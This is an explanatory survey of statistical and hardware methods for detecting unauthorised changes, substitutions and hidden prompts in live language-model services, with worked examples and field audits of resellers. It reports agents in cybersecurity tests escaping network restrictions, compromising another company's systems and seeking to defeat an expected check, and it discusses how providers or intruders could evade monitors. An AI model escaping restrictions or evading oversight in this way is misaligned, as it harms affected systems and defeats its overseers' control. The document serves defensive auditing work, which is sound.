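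The auditor could start a new test every week, at the price of a new 5% risk each time. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, have a neater solution. Their monitor opens a fresh bet of 1 at every observation, keeps all the old bets running, and adds up the winnings:

M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × (1 + λ·r(t))

Here r(t) is the amount by which the new observation exceeds the normal level of the quantity being monitored, and λ is the share of wealth at stake. A bet that opens just after the breach carries no losses from before it. The guarantee also changes, because an alarm at M(t) ≥ 1/α means that false alarms come, on average, at least 1/α observations apart. With α = 0.05 that could be one every 20 observations, so an auditor who wants no more than one in 10,000 has to wait until M(t) reaches 10,000. The proof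 holds only as the sample of normal data grows, but in the experiments 30 normal examples were enough.

### Behaviour that nobody scored

A toxicity test would pass a model that politely writes insecure code. Richter and colleagues' test can track several behaviours at once if B returns several scores, but it applies a single tolerance to all of them. Someone still has to think of each behaviour and find a way to score it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has a good measure for some of the most worrying behaviours, such as deception and deliberate underperformance.

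Even for a familiar behaviour, the choice of measure can decide the result. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found it biased because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. Each was right by its own definition. Vadlamani and colleagues think safety is in a worse state than fairness, because regulations at least contain some definitions of fairness.

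Labelling can also be too expensive when only an expert can judge an answer properly. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) keeps the rule of raising an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α but reduces the number of expert labels. A cheap predictor estimates the label for every prompt, and the auditor buys expert labels for only some of them, correcting for some prompts being more likely to be picked than others.

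Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues go further and let the monitor choose what to measure. In one version, a language model reads the incoming texts, guesses what has changed, and turns the guess into yes-or-no questions. The monitor then bets on the answers for later texts, so a wrong guess reduces its wealth but doesn't break the guarantee. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The language model found the right question without help, and this monitor detected the change faster than any that used a measure fixed in advance, except one built with knowledge of the true change.

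They also tested it on notes that an AI scribe drafted for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. All the monitors that learned what to watch were much faster than the fixed ones. This is the most promising follow-up for an auditor, because an intruder can't be sure of avoiding a measure that doesn't exist yet. However, the scribe data came from real consultations and included the doctors' edits, so a change in how doctors worked could also have raised an alarm. Synthetic users avoid that problem by drawing their prompts from the same source throughout. An auditor can also compare the text of the answers with text from a locally run copy of the model, which avoids having to choose a behaviour to measure.

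### Rare changes and ordinary prompts

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, and the tolerance makes this limit quite severe. If an intruder alters a share π of the answers, the distance D is less than π however extreme those answers are, because the network's outputs for two answers always differ by less than 1. With ε = 0.05, an intruder who alters one answer in 20 is within the tolerance, so the chance of an alarm never exceeds α, even after a million prompts. At the strictest tolerance in the toxicity experiments, the same limit applies to an intruder who alters one answer in 300.

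With zero tolerance, the test can in principle detect a change that replaces only a fraction π of the answers. But when most of the variation in the scores is due to chance, the number of prompts needed grows roughly with the square of 1/π. If detecting the change takes 300 prompts when every answer is replaced, it takes about 120,000 when one in 20 is replaced.

The prompts in the toxicity experiments also made the auditor's task unusually easy. They came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences used to test how readily a model produces toxic text. A bank's customers rarely write anything like that, and their conversations would probably reveal much smaller differences between a safe and an unsafe model. Anyone watching the traffic could also spot a customer who sends 2,000 such sentences. Richter and colleagues ran all the models themselves, so their experiments did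 not test whether an auditor could fool a vendor by posing as a customer, as the workshop paper proposed.

An auditor can compensate somewhat by asking more about whatever looks suspicious. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues designed a betting test for this. Its null hypothesis is that the system's average score is above a set standard in every group of prompts that makes up at least a certain share of the total. In each round the auditor bets against the group it currently suspects, and the limit on false alarms holds whichever groups it chooses. A synthetic user that got two odd answers about refunds could therefore spend the next 30 conversations on refunds. Some of their audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. But the test detects poor performance, not change, so an assistant that had always been bad at refunds would also fail. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a pass shows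 the system is sound only if the auditor's way of searching would eventually have found a fault.

### The cause of an alarm

An alarm means that two sets of scores differ by more than the auditor allows. An intruder could have caused that, but so could an authorised update or a new temperature setting.

The grader may have changed instead of the system, since Perspective API and most language models used as graders are also remote services that their owners can update. Richter and colleagues' procedure offers some protection, because the same grader scores both answers in each round and a change in its standards affects both. An auditor who saves the reference model's scores instead of its answers loses that protection.

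Li's *Who Drifted* addresses monitors that compare a grader's current scores with a fixed past level and so have no protection against changes in the grader. Li has the current grader regularly re-score a set of "anchors", which are old answers already scored by human judges. Because the anchors and the human scores never change, any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores must come from the grader. A second betting test monitors that gap. If it raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a set number of observations after the main test's alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader.

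Li tried this with a grader that switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash without notice, and the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the main test. The rule was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another, where the stricter prompt shifted the scores more and the anchors reacted sooner.

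With the grader ruled out, the operator's own updates are the most likely explanation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter as the prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, which only some services reveal. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, but did not try to determine the causes. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so some of these changes would be too small to affect a toxicity score. If they all affected the score, an auditor watching 20 such endpoints at zero tolerance would have a real change to investigate every one to three weeks.

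## A test that compares live answers with a trusted copy of the model

The betting test works only on behaviour that somebody has thought to score. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can avoid this limit by comparing the wording of the copy's answers with the wording of the live service's answers. If the live service runs the same model in the same way, both are equally likely to give any particular answer, whatever the subject, so a persistent difference in wording is a reason to investigate.

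### An earlier test with conspicuous prompts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether companies that sell access to open-weight models really serve the weights the developer published. Their test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then combines three averages:

distance = (similarity of two live answers) + (similarity of two reference answers) − 2 × (similarity of a live answer and a reference answer)

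Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages differ only by chance, and the distance is about zero. To check whether chance could explain the measured distance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the real one.

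With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions of five models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. In the summer of 2024 they ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Some of the 11 differed from Meta's weights as much as an entirely different model would.

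The prompts would be easy to spot, though. In the main experiments, each one is an instruction to continue a paragraph and output nothing else, followed by 100 characters of Wikipedia text that may end mid-word. Few customers write like that, and hardly any would send the same fragment ten times. A provider could catch the repeats just by storing recent prompts, as some already do to save computation. The auditor could use more natural prompts but would still have to repeat them, because the formula needs at least two live answers to each.

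### One live answer per prompt

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, moved the repetition to the auditor's own machine. Their test, which they presented at ICLR in 2026, puts each prompt to the live service once and to the trusted copy 100 times. The prompts are real users' messages from WildChat. An audit in their experiments used 100 prompts and stopped every answer at 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each prompt:

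1. A synthetic user sends the prompt to the live service and records the answer.
2. The trusted copy answers the same prompt 100 times, with the same settings.
3. The auditor uses the copy to give all 101 answers a log-rank score.
4. The auditor works out where the live answer's score falls among the 100 reference scores.

The log-rank score measures how unlikely an answer's wording is under the trusted copy. At each point in the answer, the copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely to come next. The score is the average of the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and one whose three tokens rank 1st, 1st and 20th scores (0 + 0 + 3.0)/3 = 1.0. The logarithm keeps a single very unlikely token from dominating the average. Zhu and colleagues compared five possible scores, and this one was best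 at separating altered models from the originals.

The auditor therefore needs the copy's token probabilities but, as *DiFR* (2025) points out, not the live service's random seed.

The live answer's rank is

r = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the live service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. Over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ranks that crowd towards 1 mean that the live service keeps choosing words the copy considers unlikely. Ranks that crowd towards 0 mean its answers are too predictable, which could happen if someone had lowered the temperature.

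### Four ranks, worked through

Suppose 96 of the 100 reference answers to a prompt score lower than the live answer, 2 tie with it, and U is 0.5. The rank is then (96 + 0.5 × 2)/100 = 0.97.

To check whether a set of n ranks is spread evenly, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted ranks and n evenly spaced points:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i) ]²

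Here r(i) is the i-th smallest rank. Suppose an audit of four prompts gives the ranks 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.99. The evenly spaced points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the gaps are 0.775, 0.565, 0.335 and 0.115. Their squares add up to 1.045, and adding 1/48 brings the total to about 1.07. In large samples, an unchanged model exceeds 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the auditor reports a change. Four prompts is a small sample, but the conclusion still holds because an unchanged model would have only a one in 10,000 chance of producing four ranks of 0.90 or higher.

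This test is for a single audit, so false alarms would accumulate if an auditor ran it every day. The betting method from the previous test can fix this, although Zhu and colleagues didn't try it. Each audit produces a p-value, the probability that an unchanged model would give a statistic at least as large. The auditor can multiply its wealth each day by 1/(2√p). If the model hasn't changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and this factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. Two days with p = 0.01 multiply the wealth by 5 × 5 = 25, past the alarm level of 20. The auditor has to use fresh prompts and reference answers each day, or the results won't be independent.

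### What the test catches

Zhu and colleagues summarise their results as a "power AUC". They send a fraction q of the requests to an altered model and the rest to the genuine one, simulate 500 audits, and record the share that raise an alarm. They repeat this for values of q from 0 to 1 and take the area under the curve of that share against q. This area is the test's average power, with every value of q counting equally.

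A useless test that raises nothing but false alarms would score 0.05, and a perfect one would score 1. A test that caught every change affecting more than one answer in nine, and no smaller change, would score about 0.89. The average understates the test's power to detect an edited system prompt, which reaches every user at once (q = 1), and badly overstates its power to detect an intruder who alters one answer in 20.

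| Change | Rank test (power AUC) | Gao and colleagues' test (power AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |
| 4-bit compression | 0.392 to 0.642 | 0.214 to 0.625 |
| 8-bit compression | 0.049 to 0.132 | 0.043 to 0.158 |

The jailbreaking prompts, with names like "Dan" and "Evil-Bot", were hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. Zhu and colleagues tried three of them on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the rank test had the highest score in all six cases. But these changes are fairly easy to detect. A simpler test, which pools the same log-rank scores without ranking them prompt by prompt, scored 0.854 to 0.873. An instruction to leave out certain sources, like the one in Grok's prompt in February 2025, would affect far fewer answers.

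Even an instruction with no visible effect can leave a statistical trace. In *You've Changed* (2025), researchers injected a prompt that told the model to ignore the prompt itself. The answers looked normal, but Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on simple features of the text detected the prompt.

To imitate a harmful change to the weights, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on 500 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of dangerous questions and answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the examples. It also detected harmless fine-tuning on ordinary instructions within the first pass, so an alarm doesn't show whether the new training was malicious. When the researchers substituted one of five models for another, the rank test again scored higher than the two alternatives.

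Compression stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. The rank test usually detected 4-bit compression if enough of the requests went to the compressed model. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it scored 0.049, which is no better than false alarms alone. Missing 8-bit compression matters to a customer who paid for the full model. An auditor looking for a breach may prefer a test that misses it, since an honest operator might compress the model this way. But an intruder could also make a change of about that size without being detected.

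The test's power also depends on the prompts. For 4-bit Gemma, the rank test scored 0.392 on chat prompts, 0.297 on mathematics problems and 0.136 on coding tasks. An auditor of a coding assistant has to ask about code to look like a customer, so the audit might need many more conversations.

### Live services and a missing space

Zhu and colleagues also tested four live services against copies run on their own computer. For Llama 3.2 3B, 96.2% of the simulated audits flagged the provider Nebius and 98.8% flagged Novita. The audits flagged Nebius's Gemma 2 9B 31.2% of the time and Hugging Face's Mistral 7B 18.8% of the time, both below the researchers' 50% threshold for a real difference. As a control, the researchers ran the same three models on a different type of chip, and between 5.8% and 9.4% of audits flagged a difference. The upper figure is somewhat above the intended 5%, so changing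 the hardware may alter the answers slightly. It is unknown how the two Llama services differed from the researchers' copy.

Gao and colleagues' test results agreed on the other three services, but the test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral in every audit because the service left off the space at the start of each answer. This moved all the characters one position to the left, so almost none of them lined up with the reference. When the researchers put the space back, the share of audits that raised an alarm fell to 21.1%.

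None of this involved a provider trying to escape detection. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried the test against an adversary who knows how it works. Such an adversary might use the genuine model to answer any prompt likely to produce an unusual log-rank. Lu and colleagues did simulate a provider who knows their own method.

A request can still stand out even if a real person wrote its prompt. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5 and limited answers to 30 tokens, but a customer using a bank's assistant can't change either setting. A synthetic user would have to accept the full answer and score only its first 30 tokens, and the auditor would have to get the service's real temperature from the operator. WildChat prompts would also look strange at a bank, so the auditor would need prompts about banking problems, such as lost cards.

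### System prompts and honest settings

The test compares the whole service with the copy, so the copy has to be set up like the service. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing only the system prompt on five small open-weight models. The rank test flagged one of the five when the prompt was a single space, two when it was "You are a helpful assistant", and all five when it was a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. That makes 8 alarms in 15 trials, compared with 10 for Gao and colleagues' test. When the rank test compared each of 36 models with itself under the same prompt, it flagged 2, about what a 5% false alarm rate predicts.

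Wang and colleagues count the 8 alarms as errors because they want to know which model is running. For an auditor looking for a breach, whether an alarm is an error depends on who wrote the prompt. If the auditor gives the trusted copy the operator's authorised prompt, that prompt no longer causes a difference between the answers, but an unauthorised edit to it does. This comparison would probably have detected the May 2025 change to Grok, even if nobody had been watching for talk of South Africa. An assistant that looks up customers' records is harder to test because the copy needs to see the same records.

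*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes *Prompt Detective*, a method by Levin and colleagues that tests the system prompt directly. The auditor collects several answers to each question from the service and several more from the same model under the known prompt. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a permutation test checks whether the two groups' average embeddings differ by more than chance would explain. Like Gao and colleagues' test, the method has the drawback of repeating every question.

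Wang and colleagues' own test measures which tools a model picks, not the text it writes. It gives the model 20 choices among tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools, and repeats each choice 50 times. Models have stable preferences, and the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, but a changed system prompt triggered it in only 1 of 15 trials. An auditor could run it after the rank test raises an alarm. If the tool preferences haven't changed, someone has more likely edited the prompt than replaced the model.

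An even easier clue to get is the number of input tokens, which many services report for billing. Wang and colleagues compared this number with their own count at nine live endpoints and found extra tokens at five, which suggests hidden prompts. The rank test flagged four of those five, but also three of the other four, so hidden prompts can't explain all its alarms. If the reported count for a fixed message rises overnight, someone may have lengthened the system prompt. An intruder who controls the server could hide such a change by falsifying the count or by keeping the edited prompt the same length in tokens.

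Outsiders face a harder version of this problem, because honest providers also choose their own temperatures, word-repetition penalties and default prompts, usually without publishing them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated the rank test to tolerate 16 to 18 such configurations, which nearly eliminated both false alarms and the test's power. With 200 requests, it never detected a substitute model that answered 10% of them, and neither did Gao and colleagues' test. Mei and colleagues work for a company with a rival method and used their own adaptations of both tests, so the exact zeros deserve some caution. Some loss of sensitivity is expected, though, because a threshold wide enough for every honest setting also lets small changes through.

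Their alternative measures how surprising each answer is to the copy, then picks the one temperature that brings the average for the whole batch to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. The test then counts the answers that still look very odd. It detected the main substitutes, when they answered 10% of requests, with a power between 0.33 and 1.00, depending on the model and the length of the answers. It flagged 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But a breach that shifts every answer a little could look like an honest setting. One substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

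An operator that audits its own service, or shares its settings with an auditor it trusts, can compare the service with a single known configuration. The rank test then doesn't need the wider threshold and keeps its full power.

### If the auditor has no copy

Outside auditors can use Zhu and colleagues' test only on open-weight models, because they cannot run a copy of a closed model. The developer of a closed model can run the test against a protected copy. An outside auditor without a copy or attestation (a hardware-signed statement of what a machine is running) can only compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

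The most sensitive way to do this comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who track token probabilities hourly. They average the log probability of each possible next token over 24 requests and compare it with the average over the next 24. They estimate that this costs $0.14 per endpoint per year, compared with $146 for running Gao and colleagues' test as often. It was also more accurate, with a 0.915 chance of rating a changed model as more changed than an unchanged one, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test and 0.5 for guessing. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

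Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do without them in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At a temperature of 0, a model picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt normally gets the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny irregularities in the computation decide between them, so the first token varies from run to run. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of the two.

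The auditor finds such prompts by sending random single tokens three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It then records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts as a baseline, and later checks need only three answers to each. Hourly checks costing $2.20 a year scored 0.9 on the same accuracy scale, while Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 at that price. The researchers monitored 53 live endpoints over 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that one of these changes came from redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

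Such sensitivity might help detect backdoors, even if no synthetic user types the trigger. Training a backdoor into a model usually changes weights throughout the model, which can slightly alter its answers to unrelated prompts. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia text after 42 training steps. However, neither they nor Chauvin's team tested a model with a backdoor.

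An intruder could also use LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of LoRA changed a model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and every method they compared had trouble detecting the change.

These probes also don't look like messages from real users. A bank customer wouldn't send a single random token at a temperature of 0, and a chat window wouldn't offer that setting. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses prompts in four languages and needs only a one-token reply to each. With about 120 requests, the test can be tuned so that its false-alarm and miss rates are both 10.6%. Run daily at that setting, it would give an auditor a false alarm every nine or ten days on average.

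*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that is closer to ordinary traffic because its prompts are in natural language. Every few hours, the monitor sends 800 short requests from a fixed set, converts the answers into embeddings, and compares them with a baseline from the same service. Like the betting test, it accumulates evidence from one check to the next. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, compression and a change of serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A provider could also learn to recognise the fixed set of prompts.

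Some services are too unstable for this kind of monitoring. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra reported a change, while checks of the developer's own endpoint found none. An alarm can also reflect a real change that isn't a security breach. When the monitor flagged the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

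Past answers are a weaker baseline than a trusted copy, because they can't reveal a breach that happened before the recording began. Leshin and colleagues' monitor adds a second risk by adopting the latest answers as its new baseline after every alarm. If the change was a breach and somebody dismisses the alarm, later checks will treat the intruder's version as normal. An auditor looking for breaches should keep the old baseline until the operator confirms that it made the change.

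## Field audits of resold models, and providers that try to pass them

Companies that resell access to well-known models have a reason to substitute cheaper ones, because doing so saves money and the customer sees only text. A reseller that does this is doing much the same thing as an intruder who replaces the weights, and has the same interest in hiding it. Audits of resellers therefore show how the tests perform on live services that someone may have changed.

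### Seventeen resellers and 187 papers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, which sell access to another company's models through the seller's own accounts, work in countries that company doesn't serve, and don't document where requests go. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) The definition excludes Microsoft's Azure and the gateway OpenRouter because they disclose their routes. Some of the demand comes from researchers in countries such as China, where OpenAI doesn't offer direct access.

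To find these services, the researchers started with papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, that had public code. Of 2,113 such papers, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for those APIs' addresses, found more projects and addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals. The researchers didn't rerun any of these papers' experiments, so it is unknown how many of the results are wrong.

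Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited 24 endpoints, made up of eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on three of the services, A, E and H. They chose these services because all three were popular and open to the public, and sold all eight models the researchers wanted to test.

The main identity test was LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a set of specially written questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model being sold. Three more matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did. In a test on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the correct model, so chance alone would explain about one failure in 24.

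Which models actually answered is less certain. The model sold as GPT-5 at services A and E most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet its accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33%, so GLM-4-9B almost certainly didn't answer most of the questions. LLMmap may have picked the wrong model, or the services may have sent different requests to different models. Four of the 11 failures also matched a larger or newer relative of the model on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a substitution that probably wouldn't save the seller money. Besides naming the closest match, Miao and colleagues try to estimate what share of the requests a substitute answered.

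### Accuracy and safety

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in accuracy. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, the official service answered 83.82% correctly and the three resold versions about 37%. On a test of legal reasoning, the resold versions scored 40 to 43 points lower. LLMmap still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have run the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. The three services may also share a supplier, or a fault such as cutting off long answers, since their accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

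An auditor who ran only two identity tests would have approved Service A's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the maximum mean discrepancy test, which compares the characters of two sets of answers, found no difference from the official model on the AIME problems. But it scored 40 points lower than the official model on those problems.

The researchers also sent harmful requests, disguised with four published jailbreaking methods, and had a language model score how harmful the answers were. With one method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67, so anyone testing Gemini through these resellers would have thought it safer than it was. Sometimes the resold version scored higher than the official one. GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through the official service, but on a hundred requests that difference could come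 from two or three answers.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues audited 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more.

Their questions build on *KBF* (2026), a method that uses questions about facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, which a cheaper model tends to get wrong. Such questions are harmless, and an auditor can keep writing new ones. In its own trials, KBF detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 endpoints without a substitution, but with so few of those endpoints, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

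Wu and colleagues asked each relay 25 questions per model, five times each, and compared its share of correct answers with the official service's. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. The model one relay sold as Opus 5 got 41% right, compared with 100% for the official version. A gap this large between cheap and other relays would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found no link between price and accuracy across their 24 endpoints, so paying more offers little protection.

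The audit also shows that results can go out of date within three weeks. The researchers repeated it 11 to 18 days later for 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time, and two failed only the second. One of those two was a relay selling GPT-6 Astra at the official price. Its accuracy matched the official model's in the first round but was 25 points lower in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it now sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said the prize had not yet been awarded. Wu and colleagues think this fits a relay that sends part of its traffic to an older model.

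The researchers also found discrepancies that a test of answers alone would miss. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted about 4,400. A hidden system prompt or false accounting could explain the difference. One of the three relays let customers check their balance, and it was charging for the extra tokens. Four relays returned requests to use a tool even though the researchers had explicitly forbidden tools. The researchers also screened 3,332 answers to ordinary coding requests and confirmed no case of a relay inserting anything harmful.

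Neither team disguised its traffic well. Zhang and colleagues used well-known benchmarks and LLMmap's fixed questions, and Wu and colleagues repeated every question five times. The sellers that failed had evidently made little effort to pass, so these audits provide little evidence about providers that do try.

### Providers that try to pass

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines dishonest providers that try to pass audits. Such a provider might serve a compressed copy of the model, answer only some requests with a substitute, or recognise the auditor's questions and treat them differently.

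Text classifiers, programs trained to tell which model wrote a passage, were right only about 50% of the time when distinguishing a model's answers from those of its compressed version, which is no better than chance. One of the statistical tests also did no better than chance when a provider mixed models and a substitute wrote 20% of the answers.

The formula for the maximum mean discrepancy helps to explain why a fifth is so hard to detect. If a substitute answers a share π of the requests, then

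distance(mixture, reference) = π² · distance(substitute, reference)

At π = 0.2, the distance is 4% of what it would be if the substitute answered everything, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitute equally well.

A test aimed at particular substitutes can do much better. Wu and colleagues simulated partial substitution by mixing stored answers from official models with answers from cheaper ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10% of the answers in place of Opus 5, their test flagged the substitution in 94% of simulations. But the test missed GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, in all 1,000 simulations when Luna replaced 10% of Astra's answers, and in 96% when Luna replaced a quarter. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers had picked the test questions using the same models' answers.

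A breach is even harder to detect, because an intruder who fine-tunes the genuine model leaves almost all its knowledge intact. Questions about obscure facts would probably not reveal the change. One group of researchers has also trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, and a provider could do the same.

Synthetic users are the best defence against providers recognising an audit, because they can ask new questions that, unlike public benchmark questions, a provider cannot list in advance.

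### Two verdicts on token probabilities

Cai and colleagues called comparing token probabilities the strongest software method in the first version of their paper, from April 2025, but concluded in the second version that ordinary variation in production defeats it.

Both views make sense. Suppose the genuine model gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.731 and a compressed copy gives it 0.724. An auditor who sees only text would need tens of thousands of answers to notice the difference, while one who sees the probabilities can see it directly. But the same weights don't give exactly the same probabilities every time, because chips round numbers differently and the result can depend on which other requests the server is processing. If this moves the probability by 0.01 in either direction, a single reading can't reveal a difference of 0.007.

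If the auditor averages 24 requests, as Chauvin and colleagues do, random variation of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.002 and the difference of 0.007 becomes visible. Averaging doesn't remove a constant difference, such as one between the service's chips and the auditor's. This is a serious problem for an auditor who compares a service with a copy on other hardware, though it matters little to Chauvin and colleagues, who compare a service with its own past. So token probabilities remain a good way to notice that a service has changed, but a weaker way to establish which model it was originally running.

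An uncooperative provider can avoid both comparisons by not returning the probabilities, as most services already do.

### Attestation, step by step

The alternative is to have the hardware report what it is running. Cai and colleagues looked at this too. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since 2023. In outline:

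1. The provider loads the serving software and the model's weights into the protected environment.
2. The environment computes a hash of what it has loaded, a fingerprint like LiteLLM's checksums that changes completely if even one bit of the original changes.
3. The auditor sends a new random number, so that the provider can't replay an old reply.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
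5. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate, then compares the hash with that of the approved software and weights.
6. The auditor opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the same environment, so that the provider can't attest one machine and answer from another.

With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced only about 3% fewer tokens per second than an unprotected one.

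If every step works, the auditor knows, without sending any test questions, that a genuine chip loaded exactly the approved files. Attestation would catch the compressed copy that text classifiers miss. It would also catch the substitute model that answers one request in ten, as long as every customer's connection ends in an attested environment.

However, it doesn't show whether the approved files were sound. If an insider plants a backdoor before the operator computes the approved hash, the hash matches the backdoored model, and every later check passes. The attackers in the LiteLLM case compromised a tool in the build process, and a similar attack on an AI company could produce tampered serving software with a valid signature. Comparing the live answers with those from a copy made from the same tampered files wouldn't reveal the tampering either.

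Attestation also usually describes the machine as it was when it started. An attacker who later exploits a bug in the approved software can alter its memory without changing the hash. The hardware's protections can also fail. Some machines using Intel's SGX, an earlier protected environment, still counted as trusted months after researchers published ways to break into them.

The hash covers only what the provider puts into it. Search results, and system prompts loaded from an outside database, can change without changing the hash. A relay between the provider and the customer can also edit the finished answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a provider's signature on the answer would expose such an edit but wouldn't confirm the number of tokens billed. These checks require the provider's cooperation, and the relays the team tested offered no such proof through their ordinary interfaces.

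### When rare audits deter

Audits can also deter breaches. Economists have long argued that inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when this still holds if the offender can hide the evidence.

Gans and Holden write about AI agents. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Many kept going after they had the answers they were supposed to find, because they expected OpenAI to check how they had got them and were looking for ways to defeat that check. OpenAI had no such check. Gans and Holden add that the same mechanisms apply to people, so it seems reasonable to try them on resellers and insiders.

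They find that rare random audits deter every kind of offender under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to conceal it. The offender must not be able to find out in advance whether an audit is coming. And the penalty must be able to grow beyond the loss of whatever the offender stood to gain. In simplified form, an audit deters when

a · d · S > g

where a is the probability of an audit, d the probability that the audit detects the violation despite concealment, S the penalty, and g the gain from the violation after the cost of concealing it.

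Take a reseller that could save $10,000 a month by answering every GPT-6 Astra request with GPT-6 Luna, and that faces a 5% chance of an audit each month. The savings and the audit rate are invented, but Wu and colleagues' simulations supply the detection rates:

| Share of answers from Luna | Monthly gain | Chance that an audit detects it | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | 100% | $200,000 |
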